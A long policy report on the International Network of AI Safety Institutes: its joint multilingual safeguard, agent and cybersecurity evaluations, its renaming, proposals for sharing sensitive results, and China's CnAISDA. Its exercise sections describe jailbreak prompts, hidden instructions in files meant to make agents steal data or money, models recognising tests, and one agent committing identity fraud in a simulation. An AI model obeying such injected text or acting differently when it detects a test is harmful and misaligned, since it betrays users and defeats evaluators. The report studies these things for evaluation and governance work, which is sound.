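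The reading comprehension scores differed because of deliberate choices. US CAISI told the model to reason step by step and spent extra time improving the instructions, while the other two institutes used basic instructions. Neither method was wrong, but a reader who saw only the American score would have thought more highly of the model than a reader who saw only the British score.

US CAISI alone ran the third test, on general knowledge in 14 languages. The model did best in English and much worse in languages with less training data, such as Yoruba and Swahili. CAISI had given the model worked examples in English even when the question was in another language, so the members concluded that native speakers should help design future tests.

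The correction of Singapore's score is the result most relevant to secrecy. The teams found the fault because they could read each other's code and records. In a classified test, a threat description or a set of biology questions might cause a similar error, but an institute that received only the final score could not find it.

### Safeguards in ten languages

Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led the second exercise to find out whether a model that refuses a harmful request in English also refuses it in other languages. They published their first results in February 2025 in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the full account.

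The institutes tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large from France and Google's Gemma 2, in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. They took about 700 prompts from three public collections. The largest group consisted of 251 jailbreaking prompts, written to trick the model into ignoring its instructions. The others concerned privacy, intellectual property, and violent and non-violent crime. Members then translated the prompts, producing more than 6,000 new ones.

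Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages on Moonshot, its open-source testing platform. A third AI model judged whether each answer was acceptable, and people at the institutes checked its judgments in the languages they knew. Australia repeated the Mandarin tests and Japan repeated the Japanese tests to see whether a different computing setup would change the results.

Safeguards were usually slightly weaker in other languages than in English, but results stayed within about 10 to 15% of the English ones. Protection against jailbreaking was the weakest and protection of intellectual property the strongest. In five languages, including Mandarin and Kiswahili, the models sometimes gave a warning and then supplied part of the harmful instructions anyway. Automated grading might misclassify these responses as refusals.

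Vij and colleagues recommended rewriting prompts for each culture, because a literal translation can leave an English name in the middle of a Telugu sentence. They also found the AI judge useful as a first check but in need of human supervision. Most languages had few human reviewers, and the reported results came from a single run, so small differences between languages are unreliable. The institutes did not reveal which model produced which scores, even though anyone could download both models and repeat the tests.

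### AI agents, leaks and fraud

The third exercise tested agents, which are AI models that can use tools and take a series of actions. Nine of the ten members took part. The exception was the United States, which had led the first exercise but is not named as a participant in the full reports on the second and third, and the reports do not explain why.

Members published their findings at a meeting in Vancouver in July 2025. The full report is *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026). Singapore led the strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and UK AISI led the one on cybersecurity.

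For the first strand, the institutes gave two models 156 tasks in each of nine languages. They dropped Cantonese and Malay from the previous list and added Hindi. One model was large and closed, and the other was smaller and open-weight. The tasks were of three kinds:

- a user asks for something harmful, such as a fake passport;
- a user asks for something harmless, but a file or web page that the agent reads contains a hidden instruction to steal data or money;
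- a user makes an innocent request that could go wrong, such as asking the agent to email a person who shares a name with someone else.

Most tasks came from public collections, one of which France contributed, and Kenya wrote ten new tasks on fraud. The agents used simulated tools, so they could not send real money or emails. Two other AI models judged the agents' actions, and people then marked the same records. The human markers could consult the AI judgments, but the institutes kept those judgments off the main marking sheet to limit their influence.

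The closed model behaved acceptably in 33% to 57% of tasks, depending on the language, and the open model in 14% to 35%. These figures are worse than those from the second exercise, but they measure more than safety, because an agent also failed if it refused a harmless task or could not use the tools. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30% of the harmless tasks. The AI judges disagreed with people on between 15% and 41% of tasks and were usually more lenient. In one case they accepted a request to move money from stolen accounts.

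Some problems came from the tests themselves. The institutes had to translate the tools' code as well as the tasks, and a tool could fail if a name changed in one place but not another. A simulated search tool for GitHub, a website where programmers share code, did not accept commands that work on the real site. Some agents identified the test as a simulation. One submitted an application under a false identity and added a warning that such simulations should be used responsibly. Testers could not tell whether the agent would have done the same outside a test.

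France and South Korea also ran their own variations. South Korea found that larger models generally did better and that changing the randomness of the closed model's answers made no significant difference.

### What the cybersecurity strand shows about openness

The cybersecurity strand was the closest the Network has come to the work that governments keep secret. UK AISI, the EU's AI Office and Australia tested two open models on two public collections of hacking challenges, Cybench and InterCode. Cybench has 40 challenges, which US CAISI had used to test Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. InterCode has 79 challenges, which are generally easier. Canada, Kenya and South Korea helped analyse the results.

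The three testing institutes started from the same settings and changed them one at a time. Seah and colleagues reported that changing the agents' instructions or removing one of their tools made no significant difference. The choice of challenges mattered most, since both models did far worse on Cybench. More randomness reduced one model's success but not the other's.

They also measured how much computing a fair test requires. On about half the InterCode challenges, each model succeeded in some attempts and failed in others, so the result of a single attempt could easily be misleading. Five attempts removed most of the uncertainty, and increasing the number to ten helped little more. In about 81% of its failed attempts at Cybench, one model reached its limit on the amount of text it could process. Doubling the limit barely improved its success rate, because most of the model's work was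 unproductive.

These findings are useful to a small institute that has to pay for every attempt, and they don't help a criminal choose a target. Governments can evidently share a lot of security work openly if it concerns testing methods. The United States was not a named participant, but it contributed because the testers used a version of Cybench that US CAISI had published. They ran the tests with Inspect, UK AISI's open-source platform.

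However, the strand provides little evidence about whether the Network could share sensitive material. The testers used public challenges, public software and open models, so they did not have to decide whether any of the material was too dangerous to share with a partner. They did not use UK AISI's private hacking challenges. They also left out two of the six parts of an evaluation, the description of a real attacker and the final judgment of whether the models would help one. Even so, they withheld the names of the models they tested.

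Open tests can also give results that do not apply to stronger models. In 2026 the Network's guidance referred evaluators to research in which UK AISI found that larger computing budgets did raise success rates on hacking tasks. The earlier result was probably true of two fairly weak models. A country that relied on it when testing a leading model could stop the test too early and underestimate the danger.

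A summary by South Korea's institute, Korea AISI, shows that the members had considered a more ambitious third test, with plans to rank risks and model threats. The summary also lists Cybench among the materials for the second exercise, so some members had probably begun testing hacking skills before the main cybersecurity strand in 2025. The published cybersecurity work nonetheless concentrated on settings and statistics.

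### A new name and a British coordinator

The Network's directors discussed a new name in Vancouver, after the British and American institutes both dropped "safety" from their names. The head of South Korea's institute told a reporter that some members opposed the change and it failed. Yoo (2025), in *AI safety institutes remain focused despite politics, South Korean official says*, also reported that members had agreed to keep working together despite their governments' diverging policies, and that Britain would take over leadership from the United States after November.

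The opponents had given way by December, when the members met in San Diego alongside a large AI research conference. Their group became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. In the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, ministers presented the change as a sharper focus on science that would help the public trust AI, and did not mention the earlier disagreement.

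The Americans described their purpose differently. According to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), US CAISI, which hosted the San Diego meeting, takes part to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", and intends to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the Network's discussions.

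The language is blunter than before, but the idea dates back to at least 2024, when CSIS recommended that the United States lead the Network partly because the Network's safety practices would mostly affect American companies. CSIS also saw the meetings as a chance to influence the EU's AI Office, which was about to write a code of practice for those companies. Other members therefore have to treat US CAISI as both a scientific partner and a representative of American industry. A European tester who finds a flaw in an American model might hesitate to discuss it within the Network before deciding how to respond.

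### The consensus paper and the best practice document

In February 2026 the members published eight points of agreement and five open questions, which UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out. The members agreed that an evaluation needs a clear purpose, quality checks, estimates of uncertainty, and attention to different languages and cultures. Evaluators should report each test separately, explain the main results in terms non-specialists can follow, and describe their methods fully enough for others to repeat the work.

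The members recognised that the last of these principles conflicts with secrecy. They left open what evaluators should share and what they should withhold. They expected less difficulty with ordinary capabilities that public tests can measure, but reached no common position on dangerous capabilities. The other open questions were how to set priorities, how flexible report templates should be, how to test complete AI systems, and whether every evaluation should start from an account of how harm could occur.

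The members of the Network, whose new title is abbreviated to NAAIMES, met again in Seoul in July 2026 and completed their first guidance document, *Best Practice* (2026). It is for independent evaluators who test language models with existing question sets and automatic scoring. It is marked "OFFICIAL", the lowest of Britain's three security classifications, but anyone can read it.

Much of the advice concerns mistakes the institutes encountered in their own exercises. Evaluators should record all their settings, keep complete records of the model's answers, and compare a sample of automated scores with human ones. They should also check whether models cheat by finding the answers online or behave differently because they recognise a test.

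Evaluators should also divide the questions into three sets. Two to five questions are enough for early experiments. They can use another 70% to 80% to improve their instructions to the model, and should save the remaining 20% to 30% for the reported score. Otherwise they may tailor the instructions to the questions used for scoring and report a score that the model could not repeat on new ones.

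The guidance does not cover how to write new tests, interpret results, probe safeguards or evaluate agents. It also leaves out studies of "human uplift", which measure how much a model helps people do things they could not otherwise do. Those studies are among the most relevant to weapons. NAAIMES refers readers to other publications on several of these subjects, including a 2026 paper by UK AISI and US CAISI on analysing test records. The two institutes have continued to publish joint work on methods, though they no longer publish joint results on new models.

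Individual members tried to answer most of the open questions themselves. France wrote about priorities, Singapore about complete systems, the EU's AI Office about risks, and Canada about disclosure. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published on 8 July, names the Network's members among the trustworthy parties that could receive methods for breaking a model's safeguards. This is one of several proposals for matching the level of detail to the recipient, not a policy of the whole Network. Thurnherr (2025) had examined the same subject the year before in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*.

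According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the members will next agree on further guidance, particularly on agents. They do not appear to have announced another meeting between July and November.

### Criticisms and replies

Critics questioned the Network's purpose before it first met. CSIS wanted the members to choose priorities, deliverables and deadlines, because international meetings take time from the few officials who understand the technology, and these officials also had to attend discussions at the G7, the United Nations and the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries. The members have since partly answered this criticism, as they now have a specialised subject and a usable document. The EU's code of practice requires developers to show that their evaluations are valid and reproducible, and common methods could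 save them from proving this differently in each country.

Money and staff are a more persistent problem. *Safer together*, an article published by the OECD around the time of the San Francisco meeting, named resources, differing national priorities and sensitive data as obstacles to cooperation. It recommended a secretariat to organise research, meetings and admissions, which could rotate among the members, stay in one country, or belong to an international organisation. The Network has chosen an arrangement closest to a rotating secretariat, with a coordinator but no published budget or permanent staff of its own. Britain can fill the role because it has the largest institute, but another government might have to do it with far fewer people.

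The gap in capacity also affects who controls the research. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), which studies AI evaluation in Africa, classifies Kenya's part in the second exercise as "extractive collaboration". Kenyan reviewers marked the Kiswahili answers and wrote the analysis of them, but they did not choose the models or measures, and they did not repeat the tests. There is no record that they had direct access to the models.

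This criticism is largely fair, but the arrangement was not unique to Kenya. Singapore ran the tests for everyone, and only Australia and Japan repeated any of them. Kenya did more in the third exercise, where it wrote fraud tasks and helped analyse the hacking results, though the work was still unevenly shared.

| Member | In Five Eyes | Second exercise | Third exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | No | Led; ran all the tests | Led and ran the tests on leaks and fraud |
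| United Kingdom | Yes | Helped to lead | Led the cybersecurity strand and ran tests |
| Japan | No | Helped to lead; repeated the Japanese tests | Helped to check the English marking |
| Australia | Yes | Repeated the Mandarin tests | Ran cybersecurity tests; helped to check the English marking |
| European Union | No | Took part | Ran cybersecurity tests |
| France | No | Took part | Contributed tasks; tried another set of instructions for the AI judge |
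| South Korea | No | Took part | Tried models of different sizes; analysed cybersecurity results |
| Canada | Yes | Took part | Analysed cybersecurity results |
| Kenya | No | Marked and analysed Kiswahili answers | Wrote fraud tasks; analysed cybersecurity results |
| United States | Yes | Not a named participant | Not a named participant |

In the network's work on public material, engineers and computing power mattered more than membership of Five Eyes. Singapore, which is outside Five Eyes, did more of the testing than any other member of the network. The EU's AI Office, also outside it, ran hacking tests, while Canada, which belongs to Five Eyes, only helped to analyse them.

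Kenya's participation in the Network's meetings is less clear. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2025) listed the United States among the delegations to Vancouver, but not Kenya.

People who think the institutes should be preventing harm worry about the loss of "safety" from the Network's name, since a neutral science of measurement could help companies sell AI as easily as it could help governments restrain it. The Network's defenders reply that both purposes require good measurement. Adam Beaumont, UK AISI's interim director at the time, said the aim was to help partners develop "rigorous, practical ways of testing advanced AI". Rebecca Finlay, who runs the non-profit Partnership on AI, called the Network one of the "most tangible policy innovations" to come from the AI summits and wanted to link it to the United Nations' new scientific panel on AI (Finlay, 2026,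 *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*).

The reply is convincing about method but less so about priorities. The original mission statement referred to minimising harm from advanced AI, while the 2026 guidance is meant to support "trusted adoption". Both aims need accurate tests, but someone concerned with adoption might start by testing a customer-service chatbot, while someone concerned with harm might start with a biology model.

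### Whether security work has narrowed the Network

A plausible explanation for these changes is that security became the priority, so Britain and the United States moved their most important tests into private or classified channels and left the Network with harmless questions about statistics. The members' published work supports part of this explanation.

| Aim in 2024 | Published work by November 2026 | What is missing |
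|---|---|---|
| Research on the risks and capabilities of advanced AI | An agenda for research on AI-generated content; papers on how to evaluate models | Joint work on weapons |
| Joint tests and shared results from members' own evaluations | Three joint exercises | Any published exchange of a member's own results through the Network; a joint exercise since July 2025 |
| Shared approaches to interpreting tests | The consensus paper and the best practice document | Advice on interpreting results, which the best practice document excludes |
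| Inclusion of countries in all regions | Tests in many languages; open-source tools | New members |

The timing weakens the claim. The Network took a narrow approach to dangerous capabilities from the beginning, and it had no published joint work on weapons that it could lose. Its first exercise, in October 2024, used school mathematics and came before either leading institute changed its name. The second exercise added crime and jailbreaking, and the third added hacking, so the tests moved towards security subjects over the Network's first year.

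The network's work narrowed most clearly after July 2025, when the members turned from testing models together to advising others on how to test them. Secrecy may have contributed, because an institute can discuss uncertainty estimates with nine partners without asking an intelligence agency or a developer for permission, but cannot always discuss new results as freely. But secrecy does not explain why the guidance left out agents, which the members had already tested together using public material, or why it gave no advice on interpreting ordinary scores.

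Politics and limited resources are a simpler explanation for those gaps. The Trump administration disliked "safety" as a purpose, and its institute was losing directors. Existing question sets with automatic marking are also the cheapest kind of evaluation, which suits a group with no central budget. The members said they chose this kind first because new evaluators would probably begin with it.

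Private sharing would not appear in the published record. The Canadian proposal to send jailbreaking methods to other members suggests that officials see the Network as a possible channel for sensitive findings, but there is no public evidence that they have used it this way. If they have, cooperation within the Network is broader than it looks, and the six members outside Five Eyes may know more about dangerous models than their joint publications show.

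## Proposals for deciding what the institutes should share

The Network's members agreed in 2024 to share results "as appropriate", and in February 2026 they were still asking one another what that should cover. By then, researchers had proposed at least three ways to decide. Lara Thurnherr of King's College London sorted information into three tiers in a March 2025 paper, *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*. A few months earlier, Pistillo and Stix, of the testing organisation Apollo Research, had proposed that secrecy should increase as a model approaches a dangerous capability. In *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, a 2024 commentary for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Adan, Guest and Araujo sorted countries rather than information.

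### Three tiers of information

Thurnherr wrote for the British and American institutes because the leading AI developers are in their countries, so they learn things other institutes cannot. Once an institute decides that sharing something would be useful, she wants it to ask whether the information could include a company's sensitive research or trade secrets, and whether a leak could help someone build a more capable model or harm national security.

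If both answers are no, the information is a "No Brainer" and the institute should share it with the Network by default. If either answer is yes, the information is "High Trust" and the institute should keep it from the Network for now, although it might still give it to a particular ally. If neither answer is yes but at least one is unclear, the information falls into the "Gray Area" and the institute decides case by case according to its country's priorities.

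| Tier | What Thurnherr puts in it | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| No Brainers | Lessons on running an institute; standards for evaluations and for estimating risks; testing software; definitions of an AI incident | A leak would do little harm, and other institutes would save time |
| Gray Area | Unfinished research; forecasts of capabilities and risks; detailed test methods; results for models already on the market | Partners would benefit, but methods can help an attacker and results can upset a developer |
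| High Trust | Reports of cyber attacks on AI companies; results for unreleased models; access to those models; weights and other trade secrets | A leak could expose a company's weaknesses or help a rival catch up |

She expects sharing to bring consensus, trust and capacity. If institutes agree on how to test, developers face fewer conflicting demands and have less reason to move to the country with the weakest standards. Openness also shows other governments that Britain and the United States take a shared risk seriously, which could make harder agreements possible later. Even these two institutes are short of staff, and partners who see their early findings can work on something else instead of repeating the work.

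The argument about capacity has the best evidence, because other institutes have used Britain's testing software in their own work. Consensus is less certain to help developers, because most of the institutes cannot regulate, so a standard they agree on binds nobody until a regulator adopts it. Thurnherr also warns that too little duplication could produce a research "monoculture". The Network's first joint test supports this warning, because the teams found Singapore's scoring fault only after three institutes had run the same questions.

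The first risk she names is that developers, who lend their models voluntarily, could stop if they thought an institute careless. The second is leaks, which become more likely with each new recipient. Stolen weights could help a competing state catch up, and a leaked test method might include the technique testers used to bring out a dangerous ability. Even a leaked score could lead a rival to research it had not thought worth pursuing.

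Thurnherr's second question is hard to answer with a firm no, as she partly recognises, because research that makes a model safer often makes it more reliable and therefore more useful. A cautious official could answer "unclear" to almost everything. The test also ignores urgency. If the answer to either question is yes, the information stays out of the Network, even if a partner needs it to prevent an attack. Thurnherr suggests splitting her categories more finely and revising them often, especially if governments gain the power to make companies hand over information. Finer categories would reduce the number of unclear answers, but the test would still ignore urgency.

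### Zones of danger

Pistillo and Stix were mainly concerned with timing. They wanted governments to hear about a dangerous ability while a developer was still working towards it. OpenAI, by contrast, published its safety report on GPT-4o almost three months after releasing the model in May 2024.

One proposal borrows a method from nuclear safety, where engineers break a possible accident into the chain of events that would lead to it. A dangerous AI capability can likewise be broken into "precursory capabilities", the simpler skills it depends on. The proposal's analogy is a burglar who must be able to hold tools before he can pick locks, and pick locks before he can empty a vault. Developers and institutes would agree on the chain for each danger and arrange the skills in zones leading to a "red line", a level of risk that is unacceptable without adequate safeguards. A developer would tell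 an institute about each skill as soon as its own tests detected it.

The institute would protect this information more strictly as the model moved closer to the red line. It might mark an early finding as "controlled" and classify a later one. For the most sensitive findings, it could use a special access programme, which limits access to a short list of the people with the right clearance. Institutes would also warn one another when a model reached a new zone, if the recipient could protect the warning. Pistillo and Stix suggest a "REL TO AISI" marking to allow release to cleared staff at institutes abroad.

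Unlike Thurnherr's tiers, this gives institutes a reason to talk before a crisis. But secrecy increases as the warnings become more urgent. An institute without cleared staff would hear that a model had learned something fairly harmless, and might then hear nothing more as the model became dangerous. The chain could also be wrong, because a model that lacks one skill may make up for it with a tool someone else wrote and reach the red line without passing through every zone.

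### Tiers of membership

Adan and colleagues proposed three kinds of membership for the Network:

- Core members would be countries with an established institute. They could vote, lead working groups and see everything that members shared through the Network, so they would need strong cyber security.
- Associate members would be countries whose work on AI safety was just beginning, or which the core members did not fully trust. They could join working groups and see selected material, but not vote.
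- Observers could include companies, universities and international organisations, which would advise on particular projects.

Kenya joined the Network without an institute, so it would probably have been an associate. Under the existing arrangement all ten are simply members.

Core members would not have access to everything. Adan and colleagues thought that methods for testing national security risks might best stay among institutes whose countries already share intelligence. They also advised against giving the whole Network access to unreleased models, partly because the Network cannot put pressure on a company as a national government can. Their design therefore has an inner circle above the core members, although they did not make it a formal tier. A 2024 paper for the Hoover Institution, an American think tank, made this kind of structure more explicit by proposing three overlapping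 circles of countries to cooperate on advanced AI.

Sorting countries is simple to administer, because an official only has to check who is asking, but it is also crude. Adan and colleagues still needed to sort information within their tiers, and they took their examples of safe material from a draft of Thurnherr's paper.

### One evaluation under the three designs

Suppose UK AISI tests an unreleased American model to see whether it could help criminals shut down a city's water supply. The threat description relies on an American intelligence report about a secret flaw in a pump controller. The test has 20 tasks on simulated networks, one of which involves the flaw. The testers run them on Inspect, the institute's public testing platform, and add some attack tools of their own. The developer has switched off the model's safeguards.

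The model solves 12 tasks. It can identify a controller, break into the company's office network and cross from there to the network that runs the pumps, but it cannot change the pumps' settings without setting off an alarm. The testers conclude that the model would save a skilled criminal several weeks but could not carry out the attack alone.

The proposals do not mention every part of such a test, so some of these results are inferences from their general rules.

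| Part of the evaluation | Thurnherr's tiers | Zones of danger | Tiers of membership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description of the threat | High Trust | Classified; other institutes could receive a version without the flaw | Existing intelligence partners |
| Test items | Gray Area; High Trust for the task that uses the flaw | Not covered directly; protection would probably match the skill tested | Existing intelligence partners |
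| Tools given to the model | Inspect is a No Brainer; the attack tools are in the Gray Area | Not covered | Inspect for everyone; the attack tools for existing intelligence partners |
| Access to the model | High Trust | Not covered | Institutes that have their own agreement with the developer |
| Scores | High Trust before release; Gray Area afterwards | Available before release to institutes that can protect them | Outside the Network before release; core members afterwards, if national security allows |
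| Judgment | Same as the scores | An early warning to institutes that can protect it | Same as the scores |

All three proposals would keep the intelligence report within a small group, and none could override the third-party rule. The proposals from Thurnherr and from Adan and colleagues would both give Inspect to everyone and leave private agreements to govern access to the model.

The designs differ most over how institutes should share their judgment of a model before its release. Singapore, for example, has a capable institute but is outside Five Eyes. Under Thurnherr's tiers, it would hear nothing through the Network until the model was released, though Britain might tell it privately. In the third design, Singapore would be a core member but would probably also have to wait, because Britain would have learned the result under its own agreement with the developer. Pistillo and Stix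 would let UK AISI warn Singapore immediately if Singapore's institute had cleared staff and secure storage for the information.

Their design is the best of the three for this part of the evaluation. Singapore's water company could use the time to separate its office network from its pumps without knowing the score, the tasks or the model's name. The warning could be one sentence about what models would soon be able to do. Thurnherr's questions are more useful for the tasks and attack tools, because the danger of that material depends on what it contains, not on how close this model is to a red line.

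### Who decides

Thurnherr would let the institute that holds the information choose its tier. This is quick, but an official can put an embarrassing result in the Gray Area and never take it out. Pistillo and Stix would have developers and institutes agree on the zones in advance, which makes it harder to move a boundary after a bad result. Developers would still have an interest in drawing the chain so that their current models appeared far from its end. Adan and colleagues would have core members set the rules. Britain and the United States, which have the most to withhold, would probably hold permanent seats in the secretariat through their institutes, giving them the most influence over what others received.

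Publishing the criteria could limit this discretion. One project in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026) proposes independent assessment and published criteria for the "trusted partners" in President Trump's executive order of June 2026. If the institutes did something similar, a country they turned down could at least see which condition it had failed to meet. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, offers a matrix for weighing the security risks of giving outside evaluators access to a model. The matrix could help with the part of the worked example that the zoning proposal gives no guidance on.

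An institute should also have to record why it is withholding information and when it will review the decision. Pistillo and Stix believe that UK AISI most likely marks information from developers as "official-sensitive-commercial", which is below "secret". If they are right, much of what it withholds is commercial information rather than state secrets, and the company could agree to release it. A review date matters because the danger of sharing information changes over time. Thurnherr moves a model's results from High Trust to the Gray Area on the day the model is released, and open models may match its hacking skills a few months later.

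### What a score can give away

A total score rarely reveals a secret by itself, but rival developers who see it before the model's release can learn how good the model is, and a thief may learn that the weights are worth stealing.

More detailed scores can reveal much more. If UK AISI published separate scores for each make of pump controller, readers would learn which equipment worried the government. Two totals that are harmless separately can also reveal something together. Suppose the institute first reported that the model had solved 60% of the 20 tasks, which is 12, and later removed the task based on the secret flaw, which raised the score to 63%. Since 12 out of 19 is 63% and 11 out of 19 is 58%, anyone could work out that the model had failed the removed task. Instead of treating all scores alike, institutes would do better to follow the Canadian AI Safety Institute's advice to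 analyse what people could infer from information before sharing it, which applies at least where the tests concern misuse.

Institutes can make a score more useful without making it more dangerous by stating its uncertainty. In the Canadian institute's example, a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 74% to 89%. The same calculation for 12 out of 20 gives roughly 39% to 78%. A partner that cannot see the tasks especially needs this range, because it might otherwise read too much into a small difference between two models.

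### Reasons to stay in the lowest tier

A country that received only No Brainers would get little that non-members lack, because anybody can download Inspect or read the Network's guidance. Governments are often drawn to the more sensitive work. In April 2026 the British technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said many countries were "extremely interested" in learning from UK AISI. ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* linked this interest to the institute's tests of Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that could exploit security weaknesses.

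Staying in the Network, though, takes little more than officials' time, and it lets a member influence common standards and meet other testers. Members can also do plenty of joint work that involves few secrets. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) sorts research topics by the risks of working on them with a rival. It finds tests for chemical, biological and nuclear capabilities sensitive, but considers shared protocols and methods of verification particularly suitable for cooperation. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also includes some risk evaluations as suitable, and compares such cooperation to Boeing and Airbus's joint work on aviation safety. If rivals can do this work together safely, members of the same network can too.

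A small country would have a stronger complaint if it helped with a test and could not see the results. Kenya's reviewers have already marked answers for an exercise whose models and measures they did not choose. Any tiered scheme should let those who contribute to a test see its findings, or offer them something of similar value, as defence scientists do in The Technical Cooperation Program. Countries in the lowest tier also need some ability to test models themselves. *Safer together* warned that institutes that rely on one another in critical areas could face serious consequences if a diplomatic quarrel ended their cooperation.

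### What governments have adopted

No institute has publicly adopted any of the three designs. The nearest equivalent is the July 2026 post by the Canadian AI Safety Institute, which suggests a different level of detail for each of three audiences. The public should receive enough to understand a result but not enough to misuse it. Trusted governments and evaluators could see more, under suitable controls, and developers might need full details of a weakness to repair it. If test questions are too dangerous to release, the evaluator can describe how it wrote and checked them and perhaps supply invented examples.

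The Canadian approach would share more with the Network than Thurnherr's would. She places detailed methods for eliciting dangerous abilities in the Gray Area, while the Canadian proposal would send jailbreaking methods to the Network's members without distinguishing between those inside and outside Five Eyes. The institute would share dangerous datasets only in limited cases, with recipients it had vetted and who had a legitimate need for them.

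The institute says that such material should be sent securely but does not name a system for sending it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) had already argued that the institutes would need secure systems, both for company news, such as when a developer planned to start training a model, and for collections of dangerous answers. The Network has not announced such a system. Until it does, officials will probably send sensitive material through the channels they already have, which favour old allies regardless of the tier.

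Governments have shown more interest in sorting countries. At the G7 summit in June 2026, several members suggested a "trusted partners" scheme to give allied countries or companies access to the most advanced American models, according to The Next Web's *G7 leaders weigh a ‘trusted partners’ route to America’s top AI models*. Two months later, Five Eyes ministers promised to enable "timely access to frontier models", according to the Australian Department of Home Affairs' *five country ministerial 2026* (2026). Both ideas are more about using models than exchanging test results, but they could determine which institutes have a model to test. A list of trusted countries limited to either the G7 or the Five Eyes would exclude Singapore, the Network's busiest tester.

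## China's exclusion and its own AI safety body

Any member of the Network, however small, can take part in its joint tests. China has never been a member, although its companies make some of the world's most capable AI models. In 2025 it launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) as its counterpart to the AI institutes, but the Network has not admitted CnAISDA. British and American testers study Chinese models without Chinese partners, which they can do because several leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights.

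### From Bletchley to San Francisco

China took part in the AI summits from the first one, held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Britain invited it despite strong objections, and a vice-minister of science and technology led its delegation. China signed the Bletchley Declaration, whose signatories resolved to support an "internationally inclusive network of scientific research on frontier AI safety", as DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) points out. Chinese representatives also attended the Seoul summit in May 2024, where one Chinese company, Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. But China did not sign the Seoul Statement of Intent, from which the Network grew.

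*Where's China's AI Safety Institute?* by Elmgren and Guest says that the organisers did not invite China to the Network's first meeting, held in San Francisco that November. Some Chinese experts joined parts of the meeting as individuals.

The reasons are much less certain, because no government appears to have publicly explained the decision. DigiChina reported three guesses that observers shared privately. China's bureaucracy may have been too slow to set up an institute, the organisers may have wanted only like-minded partners, or Chinese officials may have feared the embarrassment of announcing an institute and then being refused. Elmgren and Guest added that bodies in Beijing and Shanghai were competing for the national role, and that a government hoping to lead on AI governance might not want to copy a British and American invention.

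The organisers probably excluded China for political reasons. China had no institute and had not signed the Seoul statement, but this cannot fully explain its exclusion, because the same was true of Kenya, which joined. Australia also joined without an institute. China differed from Kenya mainly in being a rival of the United States, which hosted the meeting, and some American officials had reportedly opposed inviting China even to Bletchley. China's hesitation to set up an institute made the choice easier, because the organisers did not have to turn an existing one away. It is unclear whether CnAISDA has asked to join since its launch.

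### The launch of CnAISDA

Prominent Chinese scientists wanted an AI safety institute well before the government announced one. In July 2024 Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award (computing's highest honour), publicly argued for a Chinese institute that could join the new group. The same month, the Communist Party's leadership met and called for a system to supervise AI safety. Several organisations then competed to become the national institute. One in Beijing abbreviated its name to "Beijing-AISI" and hosted UK AISI for a meeting that October.

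CnAISDA debuted on 11 February 2025 at a side event of the Paris AI Action Summit. Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing led the official Chinese delegation, which kept a low profile, according to Geopolitechs' *Notes from the Paris AI Action Summit*. The most detailed study of CnAISDA, *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), found that it had eight member institutions but apparently no staff, research team or budget of its own.

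| Member | Type of body | Relevant work |
|---|---|---|
| Tsinghua University | University | Provides CnAISDA's address and telephone number; studies AI safety and international governance |
| Peking University | University | Studies how to align AI systems with human values |
| Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) | Government-backed research institute | Develops AI; brings Chinese and foreign scientists together to discuss safety |
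| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Government-backed research institute | Runs a widely used testing platform and has written tests on weapons and manipulation |
| China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) | Think tank in the industry ministry | Tests models; helps to organise companies' safety commitments |
| China Center for Information Industry Development | Body under the industry ministry | Supports industry associations; also offers testing services to the military industry |
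| Institute of Automation, Chinese Academy of Sciences | State research institute | Studies AI ethics, safety and brain-inspired AI |
| Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute | Research institute | Helped to host the Paris launch |

The Chinese government could have chosen one of these bodies as its institute, or founded a new one as Britain and the United States did. Singer and colleagues think it preferred an association so that it could avoid picking a winner among powerful competitors and keep its options open. Canada, France and India also built their institutes from existing organisations. Beijing-AISI was not on the member list, but its director, Zeng Yi, is among the experts on CnAISDA's website.

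CnAISDA is a loose association, a structure that suits diplomacy better than testing. It does not appear to evaluate models itself, and it has no known power to make developers hand them over. UK AISI also lacks that power, but it can assign its own staff to a test, whereas CnAISDA has to ask a member institution to run one.

Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister and CnAISDA's main public champion, wrote that it had government support. An official of the National Development and Reform Commission, China's powerful economic planning agency, later confirmed this, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* But it is unclear which department, if any, directs CnAISDA.

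The body's name also differs for Chinese and English readers. The Chinese name translates literally as "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", which puts development first, while the English name puts safety first. The Chinese word for safety, *anquan*, also means security, and Chinese regulators have long used it to cover the control of political content as well as physical and technical dangers.

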